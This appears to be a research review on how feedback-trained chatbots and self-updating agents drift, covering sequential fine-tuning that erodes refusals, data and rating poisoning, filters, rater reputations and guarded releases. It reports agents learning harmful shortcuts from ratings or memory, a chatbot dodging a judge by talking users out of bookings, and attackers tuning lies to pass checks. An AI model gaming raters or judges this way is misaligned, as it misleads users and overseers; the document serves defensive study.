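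Higher learning rates, which make each training step larger, and smaller batches generally made the damage worse. Adding 250 safety examples reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, but adding 1,000 left it at 22.1%, still four times the original. Later studies found similar problems with narrower data. In *RefusalGuard (2026)*, training on school mathematics substantially weakened safety in two models, though less than training on harmful data did. *DataRx (2026)* reports that the learning rate affects the outcome and that randomly mixing in safety data gives inconsistent results.

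### Three harmless updates in a row

A chatbot that learns from its users would go through many updates, so testing the effect of one is not enough. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained models on three harmless tasks in turn: completing code, summarising German news and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples, and the researchers merged a new adapter into the model after each task. They tried all six possible orders and measured how often the models complied with 240 harmful requests.

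The results for Llama-3-8B were:

| Order of training | Before | After one task | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, German, science | 5.8% | 30.4% | 30.4% | 43.3% |
| Science, German, code | 5.8% | 10.4% | 22.1% | 19.6% |
| German, code, science | 5.8% | 28.7% | 30.4% | 52.1% |
| Code, science, German | 5.8% | 30.4% | 34.6% | 33.8% |
| German, science, code | 5.8% | 28.7% | 38.8% | 24.6% |
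| Science, code, German | 5.8% | 10.4% | 22.1% | 27.9% |

On average, harmful compliance rose to 33.5%. For Mistral-7B, which was much less safe to begin with, it rose from 52.1% to 68.7%. In a smaller check on Gemma-2-9B, it rose from 2.1% to 8.5%. Three rounds of coding data alone also made Llama and Mistral less safe, so varied tasks were not necessary for the effect.

Later tasks sometimes partly reversed the damage, and the order of the tasks mattered a great deal. Llama's rate reached only 10.4% when science questions came first, but it averaged 47.7% at the end of the two sequences that finished with them. A company therefore can't test a batch of data on the original model and assume that it will have the same effect on a model that has already been updated several times.

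Tests of ordinary skills would have given little warning, since the models lost at most 2.3 points on average on the tasks they had learned earlier in the sequence. Users might even have preferred the less safe Llama, and a company that counted complaints about needless refusals would have seen a large improvement. The original model refused 72.4% of a set of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, but after the three tasks it refused only about 11%.

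### What replay and penalties can recover

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tested both remedies. They prepared 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests with helpful answers, and added these 500 examples to the data for every task. Training then minimised

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+b\,L_{\text{replay}}+a\,L_{\text{change}}.$$

$L_{\text{replay}}$ measures how far the model is from giving the prepared answers. $L_{\text{change}}$ measures how far its scores for possible tokens have moved from the original model's on the same examples. Setting $a$ and $b$ to 0 or 1 switches each remedy off or on. These are averages over three of the orders:

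| Version | Mistral: complied with harmful requests | Mistral: refused harmless ones | Llama: complied with harmful requests | Llama: refused harmless ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| No remedy | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Replay | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Penalty for change | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

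The penalty kept each model close to where it had started, including its faults, so Mistral still complied with nearly half of the harmful requests. Replay made Mistral much safer than the original but also far more likely to refuse harmless requests. Replaying equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests reduced refusals of harmless requests by 11 to 15 points in the two orders tested, but slightly increased compliance with harmful ones. Scores on the three tasks were similar across remedies. For a chatbot that was already safe, the penalty looks like the better choice, but no experiment here went beyond three tasks.

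### Why the damage varies

Forgetting is the usual explanation for the loss of refusals, and *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) adopts it. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested whether the novelty of the data matters. They had a small Llama model answer the questions in two instruction datasets, then trained it on its own answers. This did far less damage than training it on human-written answers to the same questions.

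That is somewhat reassuring for learning from ratings, because users rate the chatbot's own replies. Experiments that train a model on other people's writing may therefore exaggerate the danger. But Fraser and colleagues trained on all the model's answers equally, whereas ratings favour some over others. The experiments with simulated users showed how much that selection can change a model.

*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different cause. When developers train a model to answer harmless requests that it would have refused, it may learn to refuse less often in general and so become less safe. Ordinary harmless data did comparatively little damage in the paper's experiments. The change in Llama fits this explanation, since the model stopped refusing harmful and harmless requests at the same time.

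If they are right, user feedback could be riskier than ordinary harmless data. Users rarely reward refusals, as Meta found with heart reactions, so training on ratings will presumably teach a chatbot to answer more of the requests it used to refuse. Even entirely fair ratings could weaken refusals that the company wants to keep.

Further training does not always leave a model less safe. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained four small models on tasks with checkable answers. Safety generally fell during the first two passes through the data, then improved. Both 8-billion-parameter models finished about as safe as they had started, and a 4-billion-parameter model finished safer.

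They also found that some apparent damage was a measurement error. After training on multiple-choice or yes/no questions, models sometimes answered harmful requests with a single letter or word, and the automated judge rated many of these meaningless replies unsafe. Science questions also produced the highest figures for Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, so those replies would be worth checking for the same error, though they used a different judge. The error could not explain the damage from training on coding data alone.

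### Agents that change themselves

Some agents learn from experience they collect themselves, without a developer choosing the data. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) calls this "misevolution" when it leads to unintended harm.

Absolute Zero, one of the systems studied, invents coding problems and trains itself to solve them. The researchers ran it for 200 training steps and tested it on harmful requests every ten steps. Its safety declined gradually, even though its training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Additional safety training afterwards raised the share of safe replies only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original level. But some of the models had never been through post-training, when companies usually teach refusals, so they had less safety training to lose than a commercial chatbot does.

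Memory can have a similar effect without changing any weights. Shao and colleagues had an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through real software problems for three rounds and write down the strategies it had learned. With these notes, its refusal rate for malicious code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests it successfully carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat the notes only as references raised refusals to 66.9%. Deleting the notes would restore the original behaviour.

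The most relevant experiment for chatbots involved a simulated customer-service agent that remembered its conversations and the ratings it received. In tests every ten rounds, it behaved well until round 60, when its safety collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it apparently learned that refunds earned high ratings. A single fair-looking rating could thus do what had taken many training steps in Absolute Zero. However, each test had only ten questions, so the timing of the collapse is uncertain.

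In a more controlled test, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 case histories in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and gave them to seven leading models of the time as memories. In one case, reassuring replies had done well in the past, and the agent told a person who had been shot to breathe deeply. The models often made such choices with the memories and never made them without. The researchers wrote the histories to make bad shortcuts look successful, so the test shows that models will follow such a pattern, but not how often real ratings create one.

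### Measuring drift

To detect drift, a developer has to give successive versions the same test. Comparing each version with the original checkpoint as well as the previous one helps, because small changes can add up. If every update made a chatbot comply with one more harmful request in a hundred, each update would change only two or three answers on a test of 240 requests, which could easily be mistaken for chance variation. After 20 updates, about 48 answers would have changed.

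Chance alone can produce large differences between training runs. Fraser and colleagues trained the same model on the same data five times, changing only the random seed, which controls details such as the order of the examples. In the most extreme case, one of the resulting models complied with 73% of harmful requests and another with 82%. A developer who trained each version once could mistake that gap for drift, or miss real drift of the same size.

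Measurements inside the model are not yet a good substitute for testing its behavior. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tracked a pattern of internal activity that researchers associate with refusal. In Mistral, the penalty for change preserved this pattern almost perfectly, while replay altered it considerably. Yet the version trained with replay complied with far fewer harmful requests than the version trained with the penalty.

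A fixed test also covers only the problems its designers anticipated, so developers need repeated audits in which people look for new ones. Even then, the results can be hard to interpret. For example, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In the original version of the study, the researchers asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

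But all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answers "prime" would score 100% and one that always answers "not prime" would score zero, though neither can do the task. AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* argued that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "not prime", so the model's default guess had changed rather than its ability. The newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology, distinguishes a model's capabilities from its behaviour, because a model that can do something may still not do it in response to a particular prompt.

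Chen and colleagues later revised the test to include 500 numbers that were not prime. Accuracy on the revised test fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The June version almost always gave the same answer, which accounts for its score. But the March score is too high for guessing alone, so the criticism doesn't explain the whole drop. When asked to think step by step, the March version usually worked through the problem, while the June version usually gave just the answer. The June version did perform worse on this prompt, though it may still have been able to do the reasoning.

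The coding test was misleading in a simpler way. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran directly and passed the tests fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version had put formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running. When Chen and colleagues removed everything except the code, the June version solved 70% of the problems, compared with 52% for the March version. GPT-4 had got better at writing code but worse at following the instruction to return only code. Failing to follow that instruction could still break a company's software, so a useful test would measure both abilities.

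Averages can also hide changes that cancel out. Between March and June, GPT-4's accuracy on a medical exam fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. The June version corrected some old mistakes and made new ones. Chen and colleagues didn't know what OpenAI had changed between the two versions, so none of these results can be attributed to user feedback.

### When to change the weights

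If a user points out that a shop has moved, a company could train the new address into the model or put it in a document the chatbot consults. A document is easier to check, date and correct, and changing it doesn't affect the model's other knowledge. Changing the weights is therefore worth the risk mainly when the model needs to learn something that people can't easily write down.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* partly supports this. It compares changing the weights with methods that rewrite the model's standing instructions or keep a playbook of advice. GEPA, which rewrites the instructions, got the highest scores on changed facts, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. It also improved greatly on financial questions, then lost almost all of that gain when it moved on to biology. Updating text can apparently overwrite old lessons too, at least when the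 same instructions apply to every question. Reinforcement learning, which did change the weights, made smaller gains on changed facts but didn't lower the score on unchanged ones.

Changing the weights had a clearer advantage in a test on companies' annual reports. The model learned from one year of reports at a time and had to predict whether a company's share price would rise in the following 30 days. Each report contained very little useful evidence, so the model had to combine weak patterns from thousands of them. Self-distillation, the method that had halved the score on unchanged Wikipedia facts, raised accuracy on future years from roughly 50% to about 62%. Rewriting instructions, keeping a playbook and reinforcement learning all made these predictions worse.

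Playbooks and training were more evenly matched on practical skills. A playbook raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success rate on three-step email tasks from 32.4% to 46.5%. An 8-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from zero to 40.0% after it was trained on a stronger agent's successful attempts.

User ratings are noisy, like the share prices, but users also report discrete changes, like those in the Wikipedia facts. No method did well at both, so a company might need to separate the two kinds of information before deciding where to store each. None of the eight methods searched a collection of documents for each question, which is the most obvious alternative to changing the weights, so the comparison can't show that changing them is better.

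### No long record of one chatbot

None of these studies follows a deployed chatbot through many rounds of training on its users' feedback, with the same tests for every version. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado made three updates with data they chose. Shao and colleagues followed their service agent for 100 rounds, but its customers were simulated. Chen and colleagues studied only two versions of a real product, both of which OpenAI still offered to developers.

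Companies have better material for studying the effects of repeated updates. Meta built 15 successive versions of its AI characters and published how engagement changed, but not how each version performed on a fixed set of safety tests. Cursor's five-hour cycle could produce about 1,750 checkpoints a year, but the company hasn't published results that would show whether small changes add up over hundreds of them.

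## Tests of filters that decide what a chatbot may learn

Developers can filter a chatbot's training data before each update to try to keep it from learning false or harmful things. They can reject single messages that look wrong, reject everything from users who seem unreliable, or check whether the claims in the data are true. Researchers have tested all three approaches, mostly on small models and with simulated attackers. Each can stop some attacks but also discards honest feedback.

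### Rejecting messages and rejecting users

For *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta built a test called SafetyMix, in which half the users were helpers and half were trolls. Each user supplied about ten short messages and labelled them "safe" or "unsafe". The team used these labels to train a classifier with 128 million weights to recognise abusive language, with only 200 messages in the training set so that the task would not be too easy. Ordinary trolls gave the wrong label 80% of the time, so about 40% of all the labels were wrong.

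The simplest filter examines each message separately:

1. Split the training messages into several groups.
2. For each group, train a model on all the other groups, then use it to predict the labels in the group it hasn't seen.
3. Remove every message whose predicted label differs from the user's.
4. Train a model on the remaining messages and use it to clean the validation set, a few extra messages that help decide when to stop training. Then train the final classifier.

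The per-user filter makes the same predictions but counts disagreements for each person. If they exceed a certain share of that person's labels, the filter removes everything the person supplied. The combined method removes those users first, then the disputed messages of everyone left.

Counting disagreements by user helps because a single one is weak evidence, since it could be the model's mistake. If the model's predictions are right 80% of the time, they will differ from about two of a helper's ten labels and about seven of a troll's. Seven out of ten is probably too many to be explained by the model's mistakes alone.

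Ju and colleagues tested the final classifiers on 1,000 correctly labelled messages. The safe messages and the unsafe messages each count for half of the error rate, so a classifier that called every message safe would have an error rate of 50%.

| Who supplied the data | No filter | Message filter | User filter | Combined | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpers only | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% |
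| Half ordinary trolls | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 8% |
| Half trolls who use difficult messages | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 5% |
| Half trolls who mark everything safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Half trolls who mark everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Half careless users | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| Half trolls who send only disguised abuse, marked safe | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 5% |

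Ordinary trolls raised the classifier's error from 4% to 31%, and the combined method brought it down to 12%. Removing whole users worked less well on its own, partly because it also discarded the trolls' correct labels. The combined method found 83% of the ordinary trolls' bad examples, but only 54% of the examples it removed were bad. The classifier still improved because the remaining data was much cleaner. When all users were honest, the same method raised the error by only one percentage point.

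### Why disguised abuse defeated the filters

The last row of the table covers trolls who send only abusive messages that are hard to recognise, such as those without swear words, and mark them all as safe. These trolls raised the error to 21% without a filter and to 28% with the combined method.

The likely reason is that the filter's models learn from the data they are supposed to clean. If about a tenth of the helpers' messages were abusive, as in the collection the researchers drew on, the training set had about ten abusive messages marked unsafe and a hundred marked safe. A model trained on this data will often classify abuse as safe, matching the trolls' labels and contradicting the helpers' correct ones. The message filter found only 12% of the trolls' examples, and 71% of the data it removed was good. Ju and colleagues tentatively suggest that part of the problem was the lack of any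 correctly labelled examples of disguised abuse.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the user filter had the highest error of all even though it removed 63% of the trolls' examples and no honest ones. The validation set that the researchers used to choose each filter's settings may also have contributed, since it had only 24 messages, some of them labeled by trolls.

A company could avoid some of these problems by training its filter on separate data that it trusts. Ju and colleagues did this when they checked their findings on 81 conversations from BlenderBot 3. Crowdworkers judged 527 user messages from these conversations, and the researchers used an existing safety classifier to look for the bad ones. Scoring each message partly by the average score of the same person's other messages worked better than scoring it alone.

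This result supports looking at users as well as messages, but it is narrower than the SafetyMix result. The researchers didn't test the combined method on this data or train a chatbot on the data left after filtering. They also looked for bad messages rather than false ratings. A polite person can rate dishonestly, and the attackers imagined in *LLM Hypnosis* would have no reason to write anything abusive.

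### Learning from a stream of claims

To stop someone from politely teaching a chatbot falsehoods, a company has to check the claims themselves. Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026) tested several ways to do this in *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*. They trained adapters for three models, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, on a stream of short statements. The true statements were mostly about invented people, so the models couldn't already know them. Some lies gave wrong details about the same people, and the rest contradicted real facts the models knew. In most of the experiments, lies made up 30% of the statements.

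Some methods for continual learning train only on inputs that surprise the model, because it has little to learn from the others. Divide a claim into a prompt $x$, such as "The capital of France is", and a completion $y$, such as "Lyon". Its surprise is

$$s(x,y)=-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the completion and $p$ is the probability the model gives each token after the ones before it. The researchers trained on claims with a surprise above 1, which corresponds to an average probability of less than about 37% per token.

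A lie about a known fact is almost always surprising, because the model predicts the true answer. Models that learned from every surprising claim absorbed 99–100% of these lies, meaning they ended up ranking the false answer above the true one. They also absorbed 68–86% of the lies about invented people.

Choosing the same number of claims at random gave training data with the same share of lies, about a quarter. But models trained on the random claims absorbed only 89% of the lies about known facts, so selecting by surprise was worse than not filtering.

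The lies also appeared in free answers. Given the original prompts, the smallest model stated 98% of the lies about known facts. That is far more than the 16% from the largest ratings-based attack in *LLM Hypnosis*, probably because these models trained on the false sentences themselves. Rewording the question reduced the rate to 37% or less.

### Judges and regression tests

The obvious remedy is to have another model judge each claim before the chatbot learns it. Metales and Grabenheinrich first simulated judges that were right 60–90% of the time. The models learned nearly every lie the judge approved and very few of those it rejected, so the filter's usefulness depends on the judge's accuracy.

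Real judges made different mistakes. The researchers tested two, Microsoft's phi4 and the smaller Llama 3.2. They gave the judges a source for about half of the true claims and told them that any source they saw was correct. "Updates" here are true claims that replace something the models used to get right, such as the name of a new mayor.

| Type of claim | Accepted by phi4 | Accepted by Llama 3.2 |
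|---|---|---|
| Lie about a known fact | 5.9% | 4.0% |
| Lie about an invented person | 0.5% | 0% |
| True new fact, with a source | 99% | 65% |
| True new fact, no source | 0% | 0% |
| True update, with a source | 30% | 40% |
| True update, no source | 4% | 1% |

The judges were good at keeping out lies, but they also rejected every new fact without a source. They even rejected most of the updates that had a source, apparently because the source contradicted what they had learned in training. Such a judge would help protect a chatbot from poisoning but would also make its mistakes hard to correct. Williams and colleagues had earlier found a different weakness. Their judge stopped a chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead.

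Developers also use regression tests, which check whether an update has damaged something that used to work. Metales and Grabenheinrich tested each update on 200 known facts unrelated to the new claims, and undid the update if the model did significantly worse. They had expected this to be their main safeguard. But a lie about one person barely affects a model's answers about anyone else, so the test couldn't identify which updates contained lies.

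When the judge was right 70% of the time, lies made up 14.7% of learned claims with the test and 15.3% without it. The share of new facts learned fell from 67% to 40%, because undoing an update discards its true claims along with the false ones. Training less would have had much the same effect. Testing facts closely related to each new claim might work better, but the researchers didn't try it.

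### Using what the model already knows

A company could also compare each claim with what the chatbot said before any user taught it anything. Metales and Grabenheinrich had the original model answer each prompt, then subtracted the surprise of its answer from the surprise of the claim. They held the claim back if the difference was 6 or more, which means that under the original model the claim was at least about 400 times less likely per token than the answer.

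The check used the original model because the updated one soon became overconfident in what it had just learned. In an early trial with the updated model, the check held back 46% of true claims.

The check was evaluated by its AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen lie has a larger difference than a randomly chosen true claim. An AUC of 1 means that the check ranks every lie above every true claim, and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The AUC was 0.78–0.83 across the three models for distinguishing lies about known facts from true new facts, but 0.53 for distinguishing the same kind of lies from true updates.

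The check can therefore detect whether a claim contradicts what the model has learned, but not whether the claim is false. In the same experiment, it held back 77% of the lies about known facts and 75% of the true updates. It was also useless against lies about invented people, since the model had no knowledge for them to contradict. The same lack of knowledge makes obscure subjects easier to target with attacks through ratings. If the model learned something false in its original training, the check will also block corrections.

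An attacker who has a copy of the model can run the check first and submit only the lies that pass. About 23% of the lies about known facts passed, and these were then over four times as likely as an average lie to get past both the check and the judge.

### Sources that nobody can plant

The researchers recovered many of the lost updates by accepting a held-back claim, without consulting the judge, if a trusted source stated the same thing. They tested this with a simulated judge that was right 90% of the time. With a source for every true claim, the model learned 98% of the updates, compared with 24% with only the judge and the contradiction check. With sources for half of the claims, it learned 62%. No lies were accepted through source matching, because the test was designed so that no source supported a lie.

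In the next test, the attacker could plant sources and so use the extra safeguard to get around the judge. When 30% of the lies about known facts had matching sources, 65 of every 1,000 claims the model learned were lies, compared with 41 when it used only the judge. Honest but outdated sources didn't let any lies in, but with them the model learned only 48% of updates, down from 63%.

A source therefore helps only if the person making a claim can't also create the evidence for it. A company might safely accept changes to its own opening hours from its staff database, but anyone can set up a web page about a minor politician. None of the checks could settle a claim that was new, true and unsourced. Metales and Grabenheinrich suggest keeping such claims in an erasable memory until several independent sources, not counting copies, confirm them. This would require a way to tell independent people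 from one person with many accounts.

All of these experiments used small models and one-sentence facts. Real users also give advice, opinions and instructions, which have no single correct answer for a judge to look up.

### Giving doubtful ratings less weight

Most users don't write statements of fact for a chatbot to learn. They rate its answers, and a rating can be wrong without being a lie. Several recent methods keep suspicious ratings but reduce their influence. One of them, from Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, gives each comparison of two answers a weight $w$ between 0 and 1. If $q$ is the probability, according to the model in training, that people would prefer the answer the rater chose, the method sets the probability of the recorded choice to

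$$w\,q+(1-w)(1-q).$$

With $w=1$, this is ordinary DPO. With $w=\tfrac12$, the comparison has no effect, and with $w=0$, the model is trained as if the rater had chosen the other answer. Every weight starts at 1 and falls only if the rating strongly conflicts with the model's prediction.

Luo and colleagues also proved a limit on what any such method can learn from one rating. Suppose 80% of honest people would prefer answer A, and someone chose B. That person may honestly prefer B, or may prefer A and have reversed the rating. If honest and reversed ratings are equally common, even a method that knows the 80% figure will be wrong at least 20% of the time. That minimum approaches 50% as opinion nears an even split, so dishonest ratings are hardest to detect on the questions where people disagree most.

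The researchers then trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 20,000 preference ratings, after reversing 10–30% of them at random. An automated judge compared its answers with those of a baseline model trained by ordinary DPO on the original ratings. With 30% of the ratings reversed, ordinary DPO beat the baseline 34.5% of the time, and the new method beat it 55.1% of the time. The new method also won 52.8% of the time when no ratings were reversed, so not all of its advantage came from resisting false ratings.

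The method was not good at identifying false ratings. It reduced the weight of only 30–31% of the reversed ratings, and it also reduced the weight of 11–13% of the others. The test reversed ratings at random, whereas real attackers would concentrate on one subject. If most users share a bias, the method may even reduce the weight of ratings from the few who don't. Meta had a related problem when it trained on heart reactions. Removing suspicious examples barely reduced the bias against refusals.

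Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, consider an attacker who chooses which ratings to reverse. Their method removes the comparisons that could do the most damage if reversed, or gives them less weight, without trying to identify the false ratings. It calculates how much reversing each comparison would change the training, which depends on how different the two answers are, not on which one the rater chose.

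The test used a simple model that relied on 384 measurements of each text, and an attacker who reversed 48,000 of 160,000 comparisons. When the attacker reversed the most influential comparisons, removing 48,000 comparisons brought the model closer to one trained on clean data, reducing the KL divergence between them from 0.155 to 0.018. When the attacker was steering the model towards a particular goal, removal did only 9% better than penalising change.

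The company must give the defence an upper limit on how many ratings the attacker could have reversed. If the limit is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, the defence discards more good data than necessary. Yang and colleagues found that when attacks were small, losing this data could do more harm than the attack.

### Keeping a reputation for each rater

One rating says little about whether a person is reliable, but a company could keep track of many. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate a reliability $\eta$ for each rater while training the model. With $q$ defined as before, the probability that a particular rating is correct is

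$$\frac{q\,\eta}{q\,\eta+(1-q)(1-\eta)}.$$

Suppose a rater picks an answer that the model predicts only 20% of people would prefer. If the rater's reliability is 0.9, the rating has a 69% chance of being correct, but at 0.6 the chance is only 27%. This probability determines how much weight the method gives the rating. The method then sets the rater's reliability to the average of these probabilities across all of that person's ratings, updating it gradually as training continues.

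Cao and colleagues tested such a filter on ratings from 227 real people. In an automated comparison with reference answers, the win rate of a model with 8 billion parameters rose from 39.3% with ordinary direct preference optimization (DPO) to 44.4% with the filter. A second model's win rate rose less, from 26.4% to 28.8%.

These were paid raters, however, and most were reliable. The method also lets the model grade the people meant to correct it. Cao and colleagues warn that the method could fail if the model starts out badly misaligned, because the model might then give too much weight to the wrong ratings. A chatbot that had already learned to flatter people could lower the reputation of anyone who objected, so their later objections would count for less. Ju and colleagues leave open whether a filter's mistakes would build up over repeated rounds of training.

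*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates reliability from cases where several people judged the same comparison and disagreed. The method suits paid raters better than chatbot users, because usually only one user sees a particular reply. To use it, a company would have to show some replies to several people.

### Limiting what one person can change

Reputation systems try to identify bad raters. A company could instead limit how much any one rater, honest or not, can change the model. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied people who misreport their preferences to get a model they like better. They proved that, in the worst case, a single person can make one existing method perform almost arbitrarily badly by exaggerating a preference about something that nobody cares about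 but that influences which answers the model learns to give.

One proposed remedy takes the median of people's estimated preferences instead of the average. Suppose five people value praise at 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3. If the last person claims to value it at 100, the average jumps from 2.2 to 21.6, while the median stays at 2. Under certain assumptions, using the median leaves people with little to gain from lying, and the model approaches the best possible one as the numbers of people and ratings grow.

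Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with $k$ raters, any method that completely removes the incentive to lie achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average satisfaction in the worst case. The proof uses a classic theorem about voting, which implies that such a method must either always follow one particular person or always choose between the same two options. The median rule avoids this limit only because it leaves a small incentive to lie and relies on assumptions about which behaviours the model can learn. It also requires each person to rate a wide range of answers, and most chatbot users rate very few.

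*Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) describes a simpler limit in a memory that coding agents share within a company. Each entry has a trust score from 0 to 10, of which votes from agents contribute up to 4 points and votes from people up to 2. Each agent or person can vote only once on each entry. The system also adds imaginary votes, split evenly for and against, so that the first few real ones can't change the score much. With $v$ votes, of which a share $R$ are positive, an entry gets this fraction of the available points:

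$$\frac{vR+0.5\,m}{v+m},$$

where $m$ is the number of imaginary votes, 10 for agents and 3 for people. In the paper's example, three positive votes from agents and one from a person raise an entry's score only from 7.0 to 7.71.

This works well when the company knows who everyone is. On a public website, someone with 100 fake accounts could cast 100 votes and raise the agents' part of the score from 2 to 3.8 out of 4 points. The limit also slows down honest people, because if four engineers discover that an entry is dangerously wrong, their votes can't lower its score much.

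### What strict filters throw away

When attacks are rare, most of the feedback a filter discards can be honest, even if the filter seems accurate. The method of Luo and colleagues flagged about 30% of the false ratings and 12% of the others. At those rates, in a product where only 1% of ratings were false, it would flag about 40 honest ratings for every false one. SafetyMix was a much easier setting in this respect because half the users were trolls. Reducing the weight of flagged ratings, as Luo and colleagues do, loses less good data than deleting them.

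Filters also affect some users more than others. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three common methods for removing careless or dishonest raters from paid work, using two datasets in which earlier researchers had identified the spammers. One covered 123 people who rated how harmful conversations were, and the other covered 207 online workers who answered questions about their jobs. The methods often removed honest people who disagreed with the majority, while most spammers' answers looked like everyone else's. The spammers who stood out tended to give the same answer every time, which can look like agreement when that answer is the most common one.

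Removing the lowest-scoring 2–4% of raters worked best. Removing more than about 5% moved the average rating further from that of the honest raters. On the workers' survey, none of the methods classified people more accurately than assuming that everyone was honest. Fleisig and colleagues recommend also using other evidence, such as how long people take to answer and whether they pass questions with known answers. A chatbot company could similarly use the age of an account and how quickly it submits ratings.

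Filtering out raters can also reverse the majority's judgment. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's view of what was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They argue that people often give ratings without having a real opinion, so the new majority may be the better guide. But a company that chose a strict filter would change what its chatbot learns to treat as harmful, perhaps without realising it.

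*NUTMEG* (2025) is designed to separate consistent disagreement between groups from random or careless answers. In simulations it recovered most of the true labels, but it was less accurate for the minority group. Its accuracy for that group fell by about 4% on average as spam rose from none to a quarter of the ratings. Some items had too few raters from the minority group to tell a real difference of opinion from noise.

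Filters for factual claims are most likely to wrongly reject reports from people who know something before everyone else. A patient who reports a new warning about a drug will contradict the chatbot, and few other users will agree at first. A filter based on the model's existing knowledge or on majority opinion would probably reject the report.

The safest response is to hold such claims for a person to check instead of deleting them, but checking them could be a lot of work. In the experiments by Metales and Grabenheinrich, about 180 of roughly 670 claims were still waiting for review after all the automatic checks. If a company received a million factual corrections a month and held back the same share, its staff would have to review about 270,000 a month.

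## Delayed updates, release checks and rollback

No filter catches every false rating or harmful conversation, so some will reach the training data. A company can still limit the damage by testing the trained model before users get it, releasing it slowly and keeping an earlier version to restore. These safeguards work even if nobody knows which data was bad, but someone has to notice that the model has become worse.

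### A guarded release

Companies differ in the details, but a careful batch update would go roughly like this:

1. Freeze the batch. The company stops adding conversations and saves an exact copy of the data, with a record of which version of the chatbot wrote each reply.
2. Train a candidate on the batch and save it as a checkpoint.
3. Compare the candidate with the live version and with a fixed older version, using the same prompts for all three.
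4. Test the candidate for known failures, such as sycophancy, unsafe advice and needless refusals.
5. Release it to a small, random share of users while everyone else stays on the live version.
6. Monitor complaints and a sample of conversations as well as ratings, and widen the release in stages.
7. Keep the previous checkpoint ready to run, along with its system prompt and tools.

Comparing each candidate with a fixed older version protects against slow drift. In the theoretical example of compounding flattery, a company that blocked any candidate more than five percentage points worse than the live version would have released all 13 updates it took to make most answers flattering. If it had used the same limit but compared candidates with the original version, it would have blocked the third update.

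The small release has to be large enough to reveal rare problems. Suppose the live version gives dangerous advice in 10 of every 100,000 conversations and the candidate does so in 20. If each version handles only 100,000 conversations, that difference could plausibly be due to chance. With a million conversations each, the company should expect about 100 cases from the live version and 200 from the candidate, a difference that would be very hard to explain by chance. ChatGPT could collect that many conversations from well under 1% of its users, but a small company might have to release the update to everyone to learn the same thing. Someone also has to identify the dangerous advice, because the people who receive it may rate it highly.

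### Replaying real conversations

A company can do much of this comparison before any user sees the candidate. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's method. Two of the researchers who worked on it, Marcus Williams and Micah Carroll, had earlier trained a chatbot on the approval of simulated users.

OpenAI takes recent conversations with an existing model, removes identifying details, and cuts each one off after a randomly chosen user message. The candidate model writes the next reply, and a grader model checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of a tool. OpenAI uses the share of bad replies to forecast how often the candidate would misbehave after release. If OpenAI releases the candidate, it runs the same grader on the candidate's real conversations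 to see how accurate the forecast was.

The researchers tested this on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release, the replays predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For the kinds that OpenAI also tests with deliberately difficult prompts, the replays were right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts, which is barely better than guessing. But for GPT-5.4, the replays' estimates of how often each problem would occur were no more accurate overall than assuming no change. Many of the rates had changed little.

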